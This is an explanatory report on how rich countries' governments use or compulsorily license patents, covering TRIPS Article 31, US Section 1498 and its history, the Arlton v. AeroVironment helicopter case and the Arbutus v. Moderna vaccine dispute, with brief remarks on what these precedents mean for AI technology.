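# Government use and compulsory licensing of patents in rich countries, and what the precedents mean for AI

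## How a state can license or use a patent without its owner's consent

A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. A government grants it to an inventor, who in return publishes how the invention works. In most countries that grant patents, the law also lets the state use an invention without the owner's consent, or let someone else use it, in return for payment. *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation* (Baker, 2025) cites a survey in which 176 of 187 countries with patent laws had rules for licensing a patent without consent.

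Four such powers in rich countries have records worth studying. Under Section 1498, a US statute, the federal government and its contractors can use any patent, and the owner can only sue the government for money. The Bayh-Dole Act, the 1980 US law on patents from federally funded research, gives funding agencies march-in rights, which let them demand licences for other companies. Until 1993, Canada widely licensed medicines to makers of generics, which are copies of drugs developed by other companies. A German court licensed the HIV drug raltegravir in 2016. How far any of these powers would help a state that wanted a private company's AI technology depends on what a patent covers and what the state gets when it overrides one.

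### What a patent gives and what it publishes

The US patent office (USPTO) stresses that a patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, but does not give the owner the right to do those things. If a company patents a drug molecule and a rival later patents a slow-release tablet that contains it, the rival can stop everyone else from selling the tablet but cannot sell it without the molecule owner's consent. Similarly, a state licence under one patent does not protect the licensee from infringement claims by the owner of another, and it does not replace the safety approval that a medicine needs.

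A patent generally lasts 20 years from the date of application. In return, the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), usually called TRIPS, requires the applicant to describe the invention clearly and completely enough for a person skilled in the field to carry it out. An override is practical largely because a competitor with a licence can read the published patent and start work. The licence does not cover anything the owner left out of the patent and kept confidential, such as factory know-how, which may still be protected as a trade secret.

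As an exception to publication, US defence agencies can have a patent application kept secret on national security grounds, which also delays the patent. The inventor can claim compensation if the government uses the invention in the meantime. *Public Patent Powers*, a survey of US law in the Michigan Law Review, reports 6,057 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2022.

An owner enforces the right to exclude by asking a court for an injunction, an order to stop the infringement. *Public Patent Powers* uses a distinction from the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. If the owner can get an injunction, a "property rule" protects the patent, and nobody else can use the invention until the owner agrees to a price. If the owner can get only money, a "liability rule" protects it, and anyone willing to pay a sum set by a court can use the invention. Government use and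 compulsory licences move a patent from the property rule to the liability rule.

People have long disagreed about whether this does harm, and much of the disagreement is about how much the owner should be paid. Supporters of injunctions say that patents are hard to value, so courts will tend to set the price too low and investors will put less into research. Their opponents answer that a liability rule can preserve the incentive if the awards are high enough. US courts have moved partway towards awarding payment instead of injunctions. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent owner who wants an injunction must show irreparable injury and that money would not make up for it, and the court must also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. Courts now refuse injunctions more often to owners who do not put their inventions into practice.

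### Four ways to override a patent

A state can use a patented invention for its own purposes (government use) or permit a competitor to use it (a compulsory licence). It can also attach a condition to research funding before the invention exists, or take the patent away.

| Route | Who decides | Who benefits | What the owner keeps | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government use | A government agency, often simply by placing a contract | The state and its contractors | The patent, and the right to exclude everyone else | Compensation from the state, often after the use has begun |
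| Compulsory licence | A court or public authority, usually on a competitor's application | The competitor and its customers | The patent, its own sales, and the right to exclude anyone without a licence | A royalty (a payment for use, often a percentage of sales) from the competitor |
| Funding condition | The funding agency, under a statute or the grant agreement | The state, and sometimes other companies or the public | Usually the patent, subject to the condition | Research money at the outset; nothing more for the state's own use, but reasonable terms from a company licensed under march-in rights |
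| Expropriation | The legislature, or the executive under a statute | The state, and whoever it licenses or sells to | Nothing, unless the state later returns the patent | A purchase price or compensation, in wartime cases only as the legislature later directs |

American law contains all four. *Public Patent Powers* counts 113 express powers in 68 statutes, based on a search of the US Code for the word "patent": 40 to obtain a licence for the government, 40 to obtain the patent itself, 26 to license third parties and 7 to regulate how owners use their rights. The search ended in October 2022 and would have missed laws that mention only "intellectual property". The count is also a poor guide to how often the powers are used. US agencies routinely use patents without permission, in areas ranging from naval ships to mail processing, but they appear to have ordered very few compulsory licences,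 if any.

The line between government use and a compulsory licence is less settled than the table suggests. In *28 U.S.C. 1498 Is Not a Price Control Provision*, O'Connor argues that in government use the state obtains goods for itself or hands them out directly, outside the market, whereas a compulsory licence lets companies supply the market. Baker treats government use as a special kind of compulsory licence. National laws differ too. When the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, asked its member states about government use, 62 reported having provisions for it, but some of them pointed to their rules on compulsory licences. If O'Connor is right, a government cannot use a statute limited to government use to put cheap copies of a drug on pharmacy shelves for everyone.

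Compulsory licences began as a milder alternative to cancelling a patent. A 1925 revision of the Paris Convention, the older international patent treaty, made them the preferred remedy for abuses such as an owner's failure to use an invention. Countries have since added many other grounds. Outside medicine, for example, the US Clean Air Act has since 1970 let a federal court order a licence for technology that a company needs to meet certain emission rules. The environmental agency must ask for the licence, and the Attorney General must certify that no reasonable alternative exists. According to *Public Patent Powers*, neither the agency nor the Justice Department has ever made the request.

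A funding condition works differently because the owner accepts it in advance. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, the government keeps a free, irrevocable licence to use every invention made with its money, and a contractor working for the government can rely on that licence too. Some older statutes go further and let agencies require large companies to dedicate funded inventions to the public. A condition can also limit a product's price without affecting the patent. In 2023 the US health department funded work by the drug company Regeneron on antibodies against COVID-19, on the condition that any resulting product have a US list price no higher than in comparable countries. The weakness of this route is that it doesn't bind companies that took no public money.

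Expropriation is the rarest of the four in peacetime. During the Second World War, the US official in charge of enemy property seized at least 40,000 patents and patent applications and offered the American public free licences under them. The closest precedent for a whole technology is atomic energy. In 1946 Congress revoked all patents useful solely for producing fissionable material, banned new ones and provided compensation. In 1954 it let private companies back into the industry, but some members feared that the few firms with know-how would use patents to shut out the rest, so it gave the Atomic Energy Commission the power to license important patents to others. The US government does not seem to have bought out a patent since 1946. The Constitution requires just compensation for a "taking", which is the American legal term for government appropriation of private property.

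### The international minimum rules

Canada's licences before 1993 predate TRIPS, which WTO members concluded in 1994, but any override today has to fit within the agreement or one of its exceptions. Article 31 governs both government use and licences to third parties, under the heading of other use without the right holder's authorization. It contains no closed list of permitted grounds. A country can act without a public health emergency, although an emergency changes the procedure. Drug-industry lobbyists have suggested that an emergency is required, which 't Hoen (2017) calls a myth in *The most common misunderstanding about compulsory licences*, citing the WTO's fact sheet.

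Under Article 31(b), the would-be user must normally first ask the owner for a licence on reasonable commercial terms, and may go to the state only if that fails within a reasonable time. The treaty sets no figure for either the terms or the time. A country may skip this step in a national emergency or other extreme urgency, or for "public non-commercial use", the treaty's term for the main field of government use. In an emergency, the owner must still be notified as soon as reasonably practicable. For public non-commercial use, the government need not search for patents, and must inform the owner promptly only if it or its contractor knows, or has demonstrable grounds to know, that a valid patent covers the product.

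Baker notes that for an ordinary compulsory licence, the authority has to license each patent on a product, while typical government use can cover the finished product and its components without anyone first identifying the patents. If dozens of patents with different owners cover a product, this difference may decide whether an override is workable.

Article 31(h) entitles the owner to "adequate remuneration in the circumstances of each case", taking into account the authorization's economic value, but it sets no formula. Some countries have guidelines that set the royalty at a small percentage of the wholesale price, far less than an owner with a monopoly could have charged. If government use complies with the other rules, Article 44.2 lets a country limit the owner's remedies to this payment. A national law can therefore deny the owner an injunction against the state without breaching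 the treaty.

The owner must be able to challenge both the legality of the decision and the amount of the payment before a court or another independent higher authority (Article 31(i) and (j)). The authority granting the licence must consider each case on its merits and limit the licence to its purpose. The licence cannot be exclusive, so the owner can go on selling and licensing. It must mainly supply the domestic market, and it can be terminated once the circumstances that led to it have ended and are unlikely to return. Where a court or agency has found anti-competitive conduct, a country can waive the requirements to negotiate first and to supply mainly the domestic market, and can take the misconduct into account when setting the payment.

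Three other TRIPS provisions bear on AI. Article 31(c) lets a state override patents on semiconductor technology, including the chips that run AI systems, only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive practices. A state could use such a patent for its own public purposes, but could not license it to a chipmaker merely to get a cheaper commercial supplier. Article 27.1 bars discrimination between fields of technology in the enjoyment of patent rights, so a licensing law aimed at AI alone could be challenged. Article 73, however, lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in war or another international emergency, or in connection with military supplies. A government that could rely on that exception would not have to meet the conditions of Article 31, though its own constitution might still require it to pay.

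### Why medicines supply most of the cases

The best-known counts of compulsory licensing come from the lawyer Ellen 't Hoen. Baker reports that 't Hoen documented 100 applications between 2001 and 2016, of which 81 percent led to a licence in practice and 78 percent concerned HIV medicines. That total combines compulsory licences with government use. Her earlier count, published by WIPO, lists them separately, with 34 compulsory licences in 24 countries and 48 cases of government use in 34 countries. Both counts cover only medicines, so they cannot show what share of all overrides involve medicines. American government use includes many military and other procurement cases. Medicines dominate the disputes over licences for competitors and the political argument about whether states should use these powers more.

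The usual explanation is that a medicine has few patents, a high price and a formula that others can easily copy. This rests more on individual cases than on any comparison between industries, but the prostate cancer drug Xtandi fits it well. The requests to license Xtandi centre on three patents from federally funded research. In 2022 the drug's average US wholesale price was $130 per capsule, more than six times the price in Japan, and Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, spent over $7.8 billion on it in five years. The US drug regulator had already approved generic versions, but patents kept them off the market, according to *Public Patent Powers*. Agencies still refused to license the patents, even though Medicare stood to save a great deal.

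Drugs have relatively few patents, but companies often protect one drug with several, and sometimes with many overlapping ones. Ease of copying varies even more. A chemist can analyse a conventional pill and reproduce its active ingredient, but making a messenger RNA vaccine also requires manufacturing know-how that the patents may not disclose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization asked Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna to license their vaccine technology and share that know-how with manufacturers in poorer countries. Baker records that they refused. A compulsory licence could have removed the threat of a patent suit, but the manufacturers would still have had to work out the production process for themselves.

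## How Section 1498 moves patent liability from contractors to the US government

Section 1498, the main American law on government use, limits how patent owners can sue over that use. An owner can seek money from the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims. The owner cannot sue a contractor that acted for the government and with its consent, and no court can order the use to stop. In practice, the government can buy a patented product from any company able to make it and resolve any claim from the patent owner afterwards.

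### How Congress built the statute

In the nineteenth century, a patent owner could do little if the government used the patent without permission. The Supreme Court held in *Schillinger v. United States* (1894) that infringement was a tort, or civil wrong, for which the government had not agreed to be sued. The owner could recover only if the government's conduct implied a contract to pay for a licence. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, told this history in a 2012 opinion, which the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) excerpts in *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*.

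Congress changed the rule in 1910 by letting patent owners sue in the Court of Claims, a forerunner of the Court of Federal Claims, for "reasonable compensation" when the United States used an invention without a licence. The act did not mention contractors, but the Navy read a 1912 Supreme Court decision, *Crozier v. Krupp*, as protecting them, and left owners to negotiate with the government or sue it.

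In March 1918, with the country at war, the Supreme Court held that the 1910 act did not protect the shipbuilder William Cramp & Sons from a turbine company's infringement suit over warships it had built to the Navy's detailed specifications. Less than seven weeks later, Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Acting Secretary of the Navy, wrote to the Senate's naval committee to ask for an amendment. He warned that manufacturers now faced injunctions, royalties and punitive damages, and were reluctant to take Navy contracts.

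Congress amended the 1910 act on July 1, 1918, to cover inventions used or manufactured "by or for the United States". The amendment replaced the provision that an owner "may recover" from the government with one that made a suit against the government "the owner's remedy", and it changed "reasonable compensation" to "reasonable and entire compensation". In *Richmond Screw Anchor Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court explained that Congress had meant to free contractors "entirely from liability of every kind" for infringement in making anything for the government. The Court took the word "entire" to mean that the remedy was comprehensive and exclusive.

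Under a second wartime amendment, passed in 1942, use or manufacture of a patented invention by a contractor, a subcontractor or anyone else counts as use "for the United States" if it is done "for the Government and with the authorization or consent of the Government". Both amendments grew out of military supply, but neither limits the law to military goods. *§ 1498* (Adamczyk, Lewis and Morrison, 2021), a guide from a New York University law clinic that wants the government to use the statute for medicines, cites past uses in pharmaceuticals and financial technology.

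### From the contract to the Court of Federal Claims

Suppose the Army orders 10,000 rifle sights from a manufacturer, and a rival company owns a US patent on how the lens is mounted. The manufacturer has no licence for it.

The process starts with the contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, tells officials to put an authorization-and-consent clause in most contracts. In FAR's *Subpart 27.2*, the clause is optional for small purchases made under simplified procedures and prohibited where all the work and delivery take place outside the United States. The standard text, FAR's *52.227-1 Authorization and Consent* (2020), gives consent for two kinds of use:

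- inventions that form part of the goods the government accepts
- inventions in the machinery, tools or methods that the contractor has to use in order to follow the contract's specifications or the contracting officer's written instructions

The lens mount falls under the first. But if the manufacturer also chose, for its own convenience, to polish the lenses with an unlicensed patented machine, the standard clause would not cover the machine, and the patent's owner could bring an ordinary infringement suit against the manufacturer.

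A broader version of the clause, called Alternate I, closes this gap by giving the government's consent to all use and manufacture of any US-patented invention in performing the contract or any subcontract. The regulation prescribes it for contracts whose main purpose is research and development, probably because researchers can't list their methods in advance. Both versions cover subcontractors even if someone forgets to copy the clause into their contracts.

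The statute doesn't require a written clause. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Federal Circuit Clarifies Patent-Risk Boundaries in Government-Sponsored R&D* (2026), notes that a contractor can also show the government's consent from the way the work was organised and carried out. But the government can limit its consent, and courts then follow the limits. A written clause mainly saves the contractor an argument about what the government agreed to. A recent rewrite of the purchasing rules kept the clause with no change in text, according to *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 27* (Koses, 2025).

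Next, the manufacturer makes the sights. The Army doesn't have to ask the patent owner for a licence first, declare an emergency or find that the owner's price is too high. Adamczyk and colleagues point out that the Army doesn't have to notify the owner either, or even know that it is relying on Section 1498. TRIPS requires governments to inform the owner of a patent they know to be valid, but Section 1498 itself doesn't include that duty. An owner may therefore learn of the use only after the product is in service.

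When the owner of the lens-mount patent finds out, it may first sue the manufacturer in a district court, an ordinary federal court that can normally issue an injunction and award up to three times the damages. The manufacturer then raises Section 1498 as a defence. It has to show that it made the sights "for the Government" and that the government authorized or consented to the infringement.

The first of these requirements rarely causes trouble when a contractor delivers goods or services that an agency ordered. *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (Shumate, Hinshelwood and Neumeister, 2026) cites the Federal Circuit's observation, in a 2007 case about a hazardous-waste clean-up for the Army, that courts in such cases have "all but bypassed" it. The brief, by Justice Department lawyers, argues for a broad reading in a dispute over whether COVID-19 vaccines that the government bought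 from Moderna for the public were "for the Government", a doubt that doesn't arise with Army rifle sights. The law firm Sterne Kessler reports in *IP Hot Topic* that contractors regularly win on the Section 1498 defence by summary judgment, where the judge decides the case without a trial.

The owner then has to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, where there is no jury. The owner must still prove that the sights infringe, and the government can argue that the patent is invalid. If the owner wins, it receives "reasonable and entire compensation", typically a royalty with interest. If the court sets the royalty at $20 a sight, the government owes $200,000 plus interest, and the Army keeps the sights. Under *28 USC 1498*, independent inventors, nonprofits and companies with up to 500 employees can also recover their legal costs, though usually not if the court finds the government's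 position was substantially justified.

If the manufacturer sells another 3,000 of the same sights to hunters, the patent owner can sue over those sales in district court and ask for an injunction, because they are not for the government. Deliveries to the Army continue in the meantime.

A patent owner suing under Section 1498 still has to prove infringement. In one case, an inventor brought a lead-free bullet to an Army official. The Army declined it, developed its own and was sued. In 2014 the Court of Federal Claims found infringement and ordered a royalty of 1.4 cents a round. The Federal Circuit reversed the finding of infringement in 2016, so the inventor lost the award.

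### Who pays in the end

The United States is the defendant, but a patent indemnity clause in the contract can require the contractor to reimburse it. The standard version, FAR's *52.227-3 Patent Indemnity* (1984), covers liability and legal costs for infringing any US patent by making or delivering the goods. It excludes patents that come from applications under a secrecy order, which the contractor may have been unable to find.

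The regulation requires this clause, with several exceptions, in contracts that may deliver commercial products or services. The manufacturer that also sells its rifle sights to hunters could well have signed such a contract. In that case the patent owner would collect the $200,000 from the United States, which would recover it from the manufacturer. The owner still could not block the Army's order.

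So Section 1498 can protect a contractor from an injunction without sparing it the cost of infringement. For equipment developed specially for the military, the government will often bear that cost. For a product that a company already sells on the open market, Section 1498 may do little more than keep a patent holder from stopping deliveries. An agency head can exempt particular patents from the contractor's indemnity if that suits the government, but the regulation bars any clause in which the government agrees to indemnify a contractor for patent infringement. If the manufacturer loses a suit over its polishing machine because the consent clause did not cover the machine, it cannot use such a clause to recover the money from the Army.

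### US patents, work abroad and copyright

Section 1498 applies only to patents granted by the United States. The older text was somewhat unclear on this point, and in 1948 the Court of Claims decided a case in which a patent owner had sought compensation for use abroad. In 1960 Congress added what is now subsection (c), which excludes any claim "arising in a foreign country". The statute does not protect an American company that infringes a German patent while building a base in Germany.

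Section 1498 is harder to apply to supply chains that cross borders, as a long case about military aircraft showed. In 1996 Zoltek sued the United States, alleging that the process used to make carbon-fibre sheets for the B-2 bomber and the F-22 fighter infringed its US patent. At least part of the process for the F-22 took place in Japan. The government argued that subsection (c) therefore barred the claim, and the trial court agreed, according to the law firm Wiley's *En Banc Federal Circuit Decision Clarifies Contractor Immunity for Patent Infringement*.

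In 2006 the Federal Circuit also ruled for the government on the F-22, but for a different reason. It held that the government was liable only if a private company would have been liable under the ordinary rule on direct infringement. For a patented process, that meant carrying out every step in the United States. Zoltek then brought a claim against Lockheed, the F-22's main contractor. The trial court let Zoltek rely on another provision of patent law, under which a company infringes by importing a product made abroad with a patented process, or by using that product in the United States. The 2006 ruling had left the government's contractor open to suit, much as *Cramp* had in 1918.

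The Federal Circuit corrected this in 2012. It vacated the 2006 ruling on its own initiative, with all its judges sitting for that part of the case. According to Justia's summary of *Zoltek Corp. v. United States* (2016), the court recognised that the United States is liable for infringing acts performed with its authorization and consent. The 2012 decision revived the F-22 claim almost six years after its dismissal, as the trial court noted in an order in *Zoltek Corp. v. United States* (2014). A step carried out in Japan no longer by itself bars a claim against the government if the resulting product is used in the United States. But the Federal Circuit was still deciding appeals in the case in 2016, twenty years after Zoltek sued.

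Subsection (b) sets a similar rule for copyright. If the government infringes a copyright, or a contractor does so for the government and with its consent, the owner can sue only the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. The rule differs from the patent one in some details: compensation includes copyright law's minimum statutory damages, agencies can settle claims before a suit begins, and the owner generally has three years to sue. This provision matters for software because copyright protects computer code.

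Government consent to infringe patents does not include consent to copy copyrighted works. The standard FAR clause mentions only patents. The Energy Department's version, *Authorization and Consent* (2024), gives contractors blanket consent to use patented inventions, but a contractor sued for copyright infringement must ask for consent to copy the work. The department then considers mainly whether its programme needs the copy. Other subsections of Section 1498 deal with protected plant varieties, semiconductor layouts and certain designs, but none mentions trade secrets.

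### The Mars helicopter

In February 2026 the Federal Circuit applied these rules to Ingenuity, the small helicopter NASA flew on Mars. Paul and David Arlton owned a US patent on a rotary-wing vehicle with two rotors turning in opposite directions. From 2005 their company, Lite Machines, developed the technology under military contracts for small businesses. In 2016 the Air Force told them there would be no further contracts, and they closed the company.

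Meanwhile, the drone maker AeroVironment had become a subcontractor on Ingenuity. The California Institute of Technology ran the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) under a contract with NASA, and JPL hired AeroVironment. Both the NASA contract and AeroVironment's subcontracts contained the broad form of consent. The Arltons sued AeroVironment in a California district court in 2020, and AeroVironment raised Section 1498 as a defense.

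The Arltons argued that the government could not validly consent to AeroVironment's infringement because it should have given the work to Lite Machines. Under a federal statute on small-business research, agencies must award follow-on contracts, "to the greatest extent practicable", to the company that developed the technology. Judge Stark (2026), writing for a three-judge panel in *Arlton v. AeroVironment, Inc.*, rejected this argument. He wrote that the small-business statute guides who gets a contract, while Section 1498 determines whom a patent owner can sue and where. Even if the government had broken the contracting rule, Lite Machines would have had to challenge the award in the Court of Federal Claims.

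The harder facts concerned "Terry", a copy of Ingenuity that AeroVironment built for use on Earth. The Arltons learned of it in 2021, when a company executive demonstrated it on *60 Minutes*. AeroVironment's technical lead testified that Terry was primarily "a marketing visual aid", although he also declared that the company had built it to meet the needs of JPL and NASA. The Arltons argued that JPL had not identified a use for Terry until months after AeroVironment finished it.

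Stark accepted that a jury might find AeroVironment had not originally built Terry for the government, but held that this would not change the result. JPL later used Terry for acoustic tests, and the government expressly consented to its manufacture. The government repeated that consent in its brief in the appeal, years after AeroVironment built the machine, to remove any doubt.

The panel also protected the demonstrations at public events and for potential investors, including SpaceX. They may have improved AeroVironment's reputation, but there was no evidence that the company had profited from them or offered Terry for sale. The government said that Section 1498 did not automatically exclude this marketing, but took no position on whether the statute covered it. Offers for sale or commercial profits could lead to a different result, according to a law firm's summary of the case (Knobbe,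 2026).

The decision is nonprecedential, so it doesn't bind later panels. It addresses only who can be sued, not whether either helicopter infringed the patent. The ruling on Terry still shows that a patent owner with good evidence that a contractor built something for its own purposes can lose its case against the contractor if the government later finds a use for the product and consents. The owner can then seek money from the United States, but it can't get an injunction against the contractor over that use.

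The Arltons also tried to add claims that AeroVironment had taken their trade secrets. The district court refused because the claims came too late, and much of the information about Ingenuity they relied on was already public. The Federal Circuit upheld that refusal, so neither court decided whether a contractor with the government's consent could be liable for using someone else's trade secrets.

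## Whether products bought for the public count as "for the Government"

Governments buy many products to give to the public, such as vaccines and emergency supplies, as well as products they keep, such as the Army's rifle sights. In February 2026 a federal judge in *Arbutus v. Moderna*, a patent dispute over COVID-19 vaccines, held that a product the government buys for the public is generally not "for the Government", so Section 1498 does not protect the company that makes it. Moderna has appealed. If the ruling stands, a patent owner can sue the manufacturer of such a product even when the government bought every unit and consented to the infringement.

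### The contract and the patents

Moderna's vaccine uses tiny particles of fat, called lipid nanoparticles, to protect its fragile messenger RNA on the way into the body's cells. Arbutus Biopharma and Genevant Sciences held patents on such particles, and they sued Moderna in Delaware in February 2022.

Moderna supplied the disputed doses under a contract it signed with the Army in August 2020, as part of the federal vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed. The contract included Alternate I, the broad form of the consent clause. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, Moderna sold 500,001,540 doses under the contract and the government spent about $8.2 billion on them, or roughly $16 a dose. About 6 million doses went to federal employees and the rest to the general public.

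Moderna first raised Section 1498 in May 2022. In its *Statement Regarding Section 1498 Motion* (2022), the company said the plaintiffs had sued "the wrong party in the wrong court". The judge at the time refused to dismiss the claims at that early stage, because neither the complaint nor the contract clearly showed that Moderna had developed the vaccine for the government. In February 2023, the government told the court that it had consented to any infringement and that the patent owners should be suing the United States.

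### Judge Wolson's reading

In a ruling on February 2, 2026, Judge Joshua Wolson, who had taken over the case, accepted that the government had given its consent. Arbutus argued that the consent was void because Moderna had obtained the contract by fraud, but Wolson found no binding case that let an outsider challenge the contract on that ground. The remaining question was the meaning of "for the Government", which the statute does not define.

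Wolson consulted dictionaries from around the time Congress wrote the law. One from 1901 described "for" as a word that introduces the intended recipient. Another, from 1910, defined "government" with phrases such as "the administration" and "a state". He concluded that the intended recipient must be the government "as an entity" rather than the public it represents. The dictionaries only weakly support this. Moderna objects, in an appeal brief summarised by the patent lawyer Noonan (2026), that Wolson picked one of 31 definitions of "for". One definition of "government" he quoted is "a commonwealth", which could well include the people.

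His argument from the structure of the statute is better. The statute requires both that the government consent and that the work be "for the Government". Wolson reasoned that if a benefit to the public were enough to meet the second requirement, consent would satisfy both, because one could infer from it that the government saw a public benefit. To give the second requirement a separate meaning, he read it to require that the government itself receive the benefit.

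Wolson's main precedent was *Larson v. United States*, a 1992 Claims Court decision. Healthcare providers had used patented splints and casts on patients in programmes such as Medicare, and the government had reimbursed the cost. The court held that this was not use for the government, because medical care is "for the benefit of the patient". Wolson found the vaccines indistinguishable from the splints. He also noted that the Army contract referred to improving patient care and reducing the impact of COVID-19 on "the nation and its people".

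He treated the employee doses differently because the government had distributed them to keep itself running. For this purpose, he wrote, they were like the cellphones, paper and staples the government buys for its staff. Direct infringement claims over those doses belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

Wolson also held that Section 1498 does not cover indirect infringement, which means inducing or helping someone else to infringe. Arbutus could therefore have pursued some claims against Moderna even over the employee doses, although the parties later agreed to a judgment for Moderna on all the claims about those doses. The appeal also covers this point, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Arbutus Biopharma Corp. v. Moderna, Inc*. If the ruling stands, a patent owner who loses a direct infringement claim could bring much the same complaint as an indirect infringement claim.

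### The government's case for a broad reading

In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the Federal Circuit to reverse. Its lawyers, Shumate and colleagues, argue that a purchase is a benefit to the government, because an agency that signs a contract has decided it needs the product to carry out its policies, and on delivery it gets what it paid for. They conclude that if a purchase contract contains a consent clause that covers the infringement, the court has nothing more to decide.

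This seems to make "for the Government" redundant, as Wolson objected. Shumate and colleagues respond with an older case about a company that leased offshore drilling rights. The company needed federal approval for how it installed its platform, but the drilling was not a government function that officials had asked it to carry out. The phrase can therefore exclude some activities that the government has approved, though in their view it would never exclude a direct purchase with a suitable consent clause.

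They also have a good textual point. The statute covers the "use" of an invention as well as its "manufacture", and using a patented method to clean up a waste site delivers nothing to anyone, so "for" cannot simply mean "delivered to". If the government had made the vaccine in its own factory, the patent owner could have sued only the United States, whoever received the injections. Under Wolson's reading, that would change if the government hired a company to do the same work.

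The most awkward precedent for Wolson is *Advanced Software Design v. Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis*, a 2009 Federal Circuit decision that he does not mention in his analysis of Section 1498. Regional Federal Reserve Banks used a company's software to detect fraudulent Treasury checks. Although the Treasury had not signed the contract and did not run the software, the court held that the use was for the government because it helped prevent fraud in Treasury checks and saved the Treasury investigative work. The court also cited an earlier case about satellites that Britain would own but that were vital to American defence.

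These cases make it hard to argue that the government must end up with the product, but they don't settle the vaccine case. In *Advanced Software*, the Treasury was protecting its own money, while a vaccination campaign mainly protects people and saves the government money as a result. A court could follow that decision and still find the saving incidental, which would not be enough under Section 1498.

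Wolson's use of *Larson* is the weakest part of his opinion. In that case, the government paid for treatment that others had chosen, but it had not ordered the splints or consented to infringement. The Federal Circuit has since explained the decision by pointing out that the government neither required those devices nor controlled the providers. By contrast, the Army ordered the vaccine in advance. According to Noonan's summary of Moderna's brief, the government also tracked each dose, signed agreements with every state on how to use the doses, and hired the distributor McKesson to deliver them where officials directed.

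Much of the government's brief is about the consequences for federal purchasing. A patent owner could ask a district court to stop a contractor halfway through an order, a danger Congress tried to remove in 1918. Companies that feared triple damages might refuse government work or raise their prices. When agencies buy goods, they often don't know who will receive them. Medicines in the national emergency stockpile, for example, might go to states, private recipients or other countries.

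The stockpile problem is serious because a company needs to know whether it is protected before it signs a contract. The risk of an injunction is harder to judge. Under the *eBay* test, a court must weigh the public interest, so a judge seems very unlikely to halt a vaccination campaign in a pandemic. An injunction would be more likely against a product that few people urgently need.

The fear that contractors will stay away is plausible. The National Association of Manufacturers (2026) also stresses that the statute encourages companies to sell to the government, and Duke University law professor Arti Rai made a similar point in Bloomberg Law's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026). But this is a prediction, and the government's brief does not name a company that has turned down an order because of the ruling.

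### The case for leaving the public doses out

Seventeen former judges, former officials and scholars support Wolson's result. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus of Former Judges, Former Officials, and Academic Scholars*, they describe Section 1498 as an eminent domain statute, a law under which the state takes private property and pays for it. They argue that the government is subsidising private transactions when it pays for vaccines that private companies distribute to private citizens, and that the statute therefore does not apply.

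They also rely on the wording of the contract, which called for doses "for the United States Government (USG) and the US population". They argue that the contract would not have needed to name both if the population were part of the government. The government reads the same passage as describing a single national response to the pandemic, with the Army as the buyer.

The contract's wording supports the scholars' view better than their comparison with eminent domain does. Governments routinely take land for roads and parks that the public will use, and nobody regards this as merely a subsidy to those users. "Subsidy" also fits the reimbursed splints in *Larson* better than it fits doses that the Army ordered and the government says it owned.

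The American Intellectual Property Law Association takes a middle position. AIPLA (2026) argues that courts must decide whether a purchase meets both requirements, and that neither the standard consent clause nor the government's own opinion settles the question. This would prevent an agency from extending Section 1498 to any product it likes just by adding a contract clause.

Yet AIPLA also wants the Federal Circuit to reverse Wolson. It argues that buying at least some of the public doses was for the government, partly because the pandemic directly affected the government's operations and revenues. This argument fits *Advanced Software* well, since it depends on a benefit to the government itself without requiring that federal employees receive the product. If the court accepted it, Moderna would win on facts that few other contractors could match.

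### What the settlement left open

The parties settled less than a week before a jury trial due to start in March 2026, but the settlement let the Section 1498 dispute continue. Moderna agreed to pay $950 million in July to end the litigation worldwide, and consented to a judgment that it had infringed four patents and that the patents were not invalid. In return, it received a non-exclusive licence to use the nanoparticle technology against infectious diseases, according to IPWatchdog's *Moderna Settles with Genevant and Arbutus, Ending LNP Patent Dispute*.

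Moderna (2026) said it would pay up to $1.3 billion more within 90 days if the Federal Circuit affirmed its liability, with the amount depending on the scope of the decision. MoFo (2026), the law firm that represented Arbutus, also describes an upfront payment and a contingent one. Federal courts generally won't answer a purely theoretical question after a settlement, but the lawyer Coby Nixon told Bloomberg Law that making part of the payment depend on the appeal kept a real dispute for the court to decide.

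Accounts of the refund terms conflict. ip fray's *Moderna appeals to save $1.3 billion patent dispute payout* (2026) reported that Arbutus and Genevant would return all the payments, which would include the $950 million, if the appeal succeeded. Under the narrower terms in Moderna's own statement, the company owes nothing more if it wins the appeal. If it loses, makes the additional payment and then prevails at a later stage, such as in the Supreme Court, the patent owners refund "the full payment plus interest", which in context means the additional payment. The patent owners' press release, as IPWatchdog reports it, also makes only the $1.3 billion depend on the appeal.

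ip fray also reported that a split ruling would reduce the extra payment in proportion to the number of doses. If the court left half of the 494 million public doses exposed to liability, Moderna would pay about $650 million. The full $1.3 billion works out at about $2.63 per public dose, or 16 percent of what the government paid. The companies chose that figure while facing a jury trial, so it is a poor guide to what the Court of Federal Claims would award.

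Arbutus and Genevant also sued the United States in that court on March 19, 2026. If Moderna wins its appeal, they would seek payment for the public doses through this suit. The government has not admitted that the vaccine infringes their patents, and has reserved its defences. A victory for Moderna could therefore leave taxpayers with a large bill, or the patent owners with nothing beyond the $950 million.

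### The government's licence did not protect Moderna

Northwestern University sued Moderna in October 2024 over three other patents on lipid nanoparticles. Moderna raised a defence separate from Section 1498, arguing that as the government's supplier it should benefit from the federal government's Bayh-Dole licence to the university's patents.

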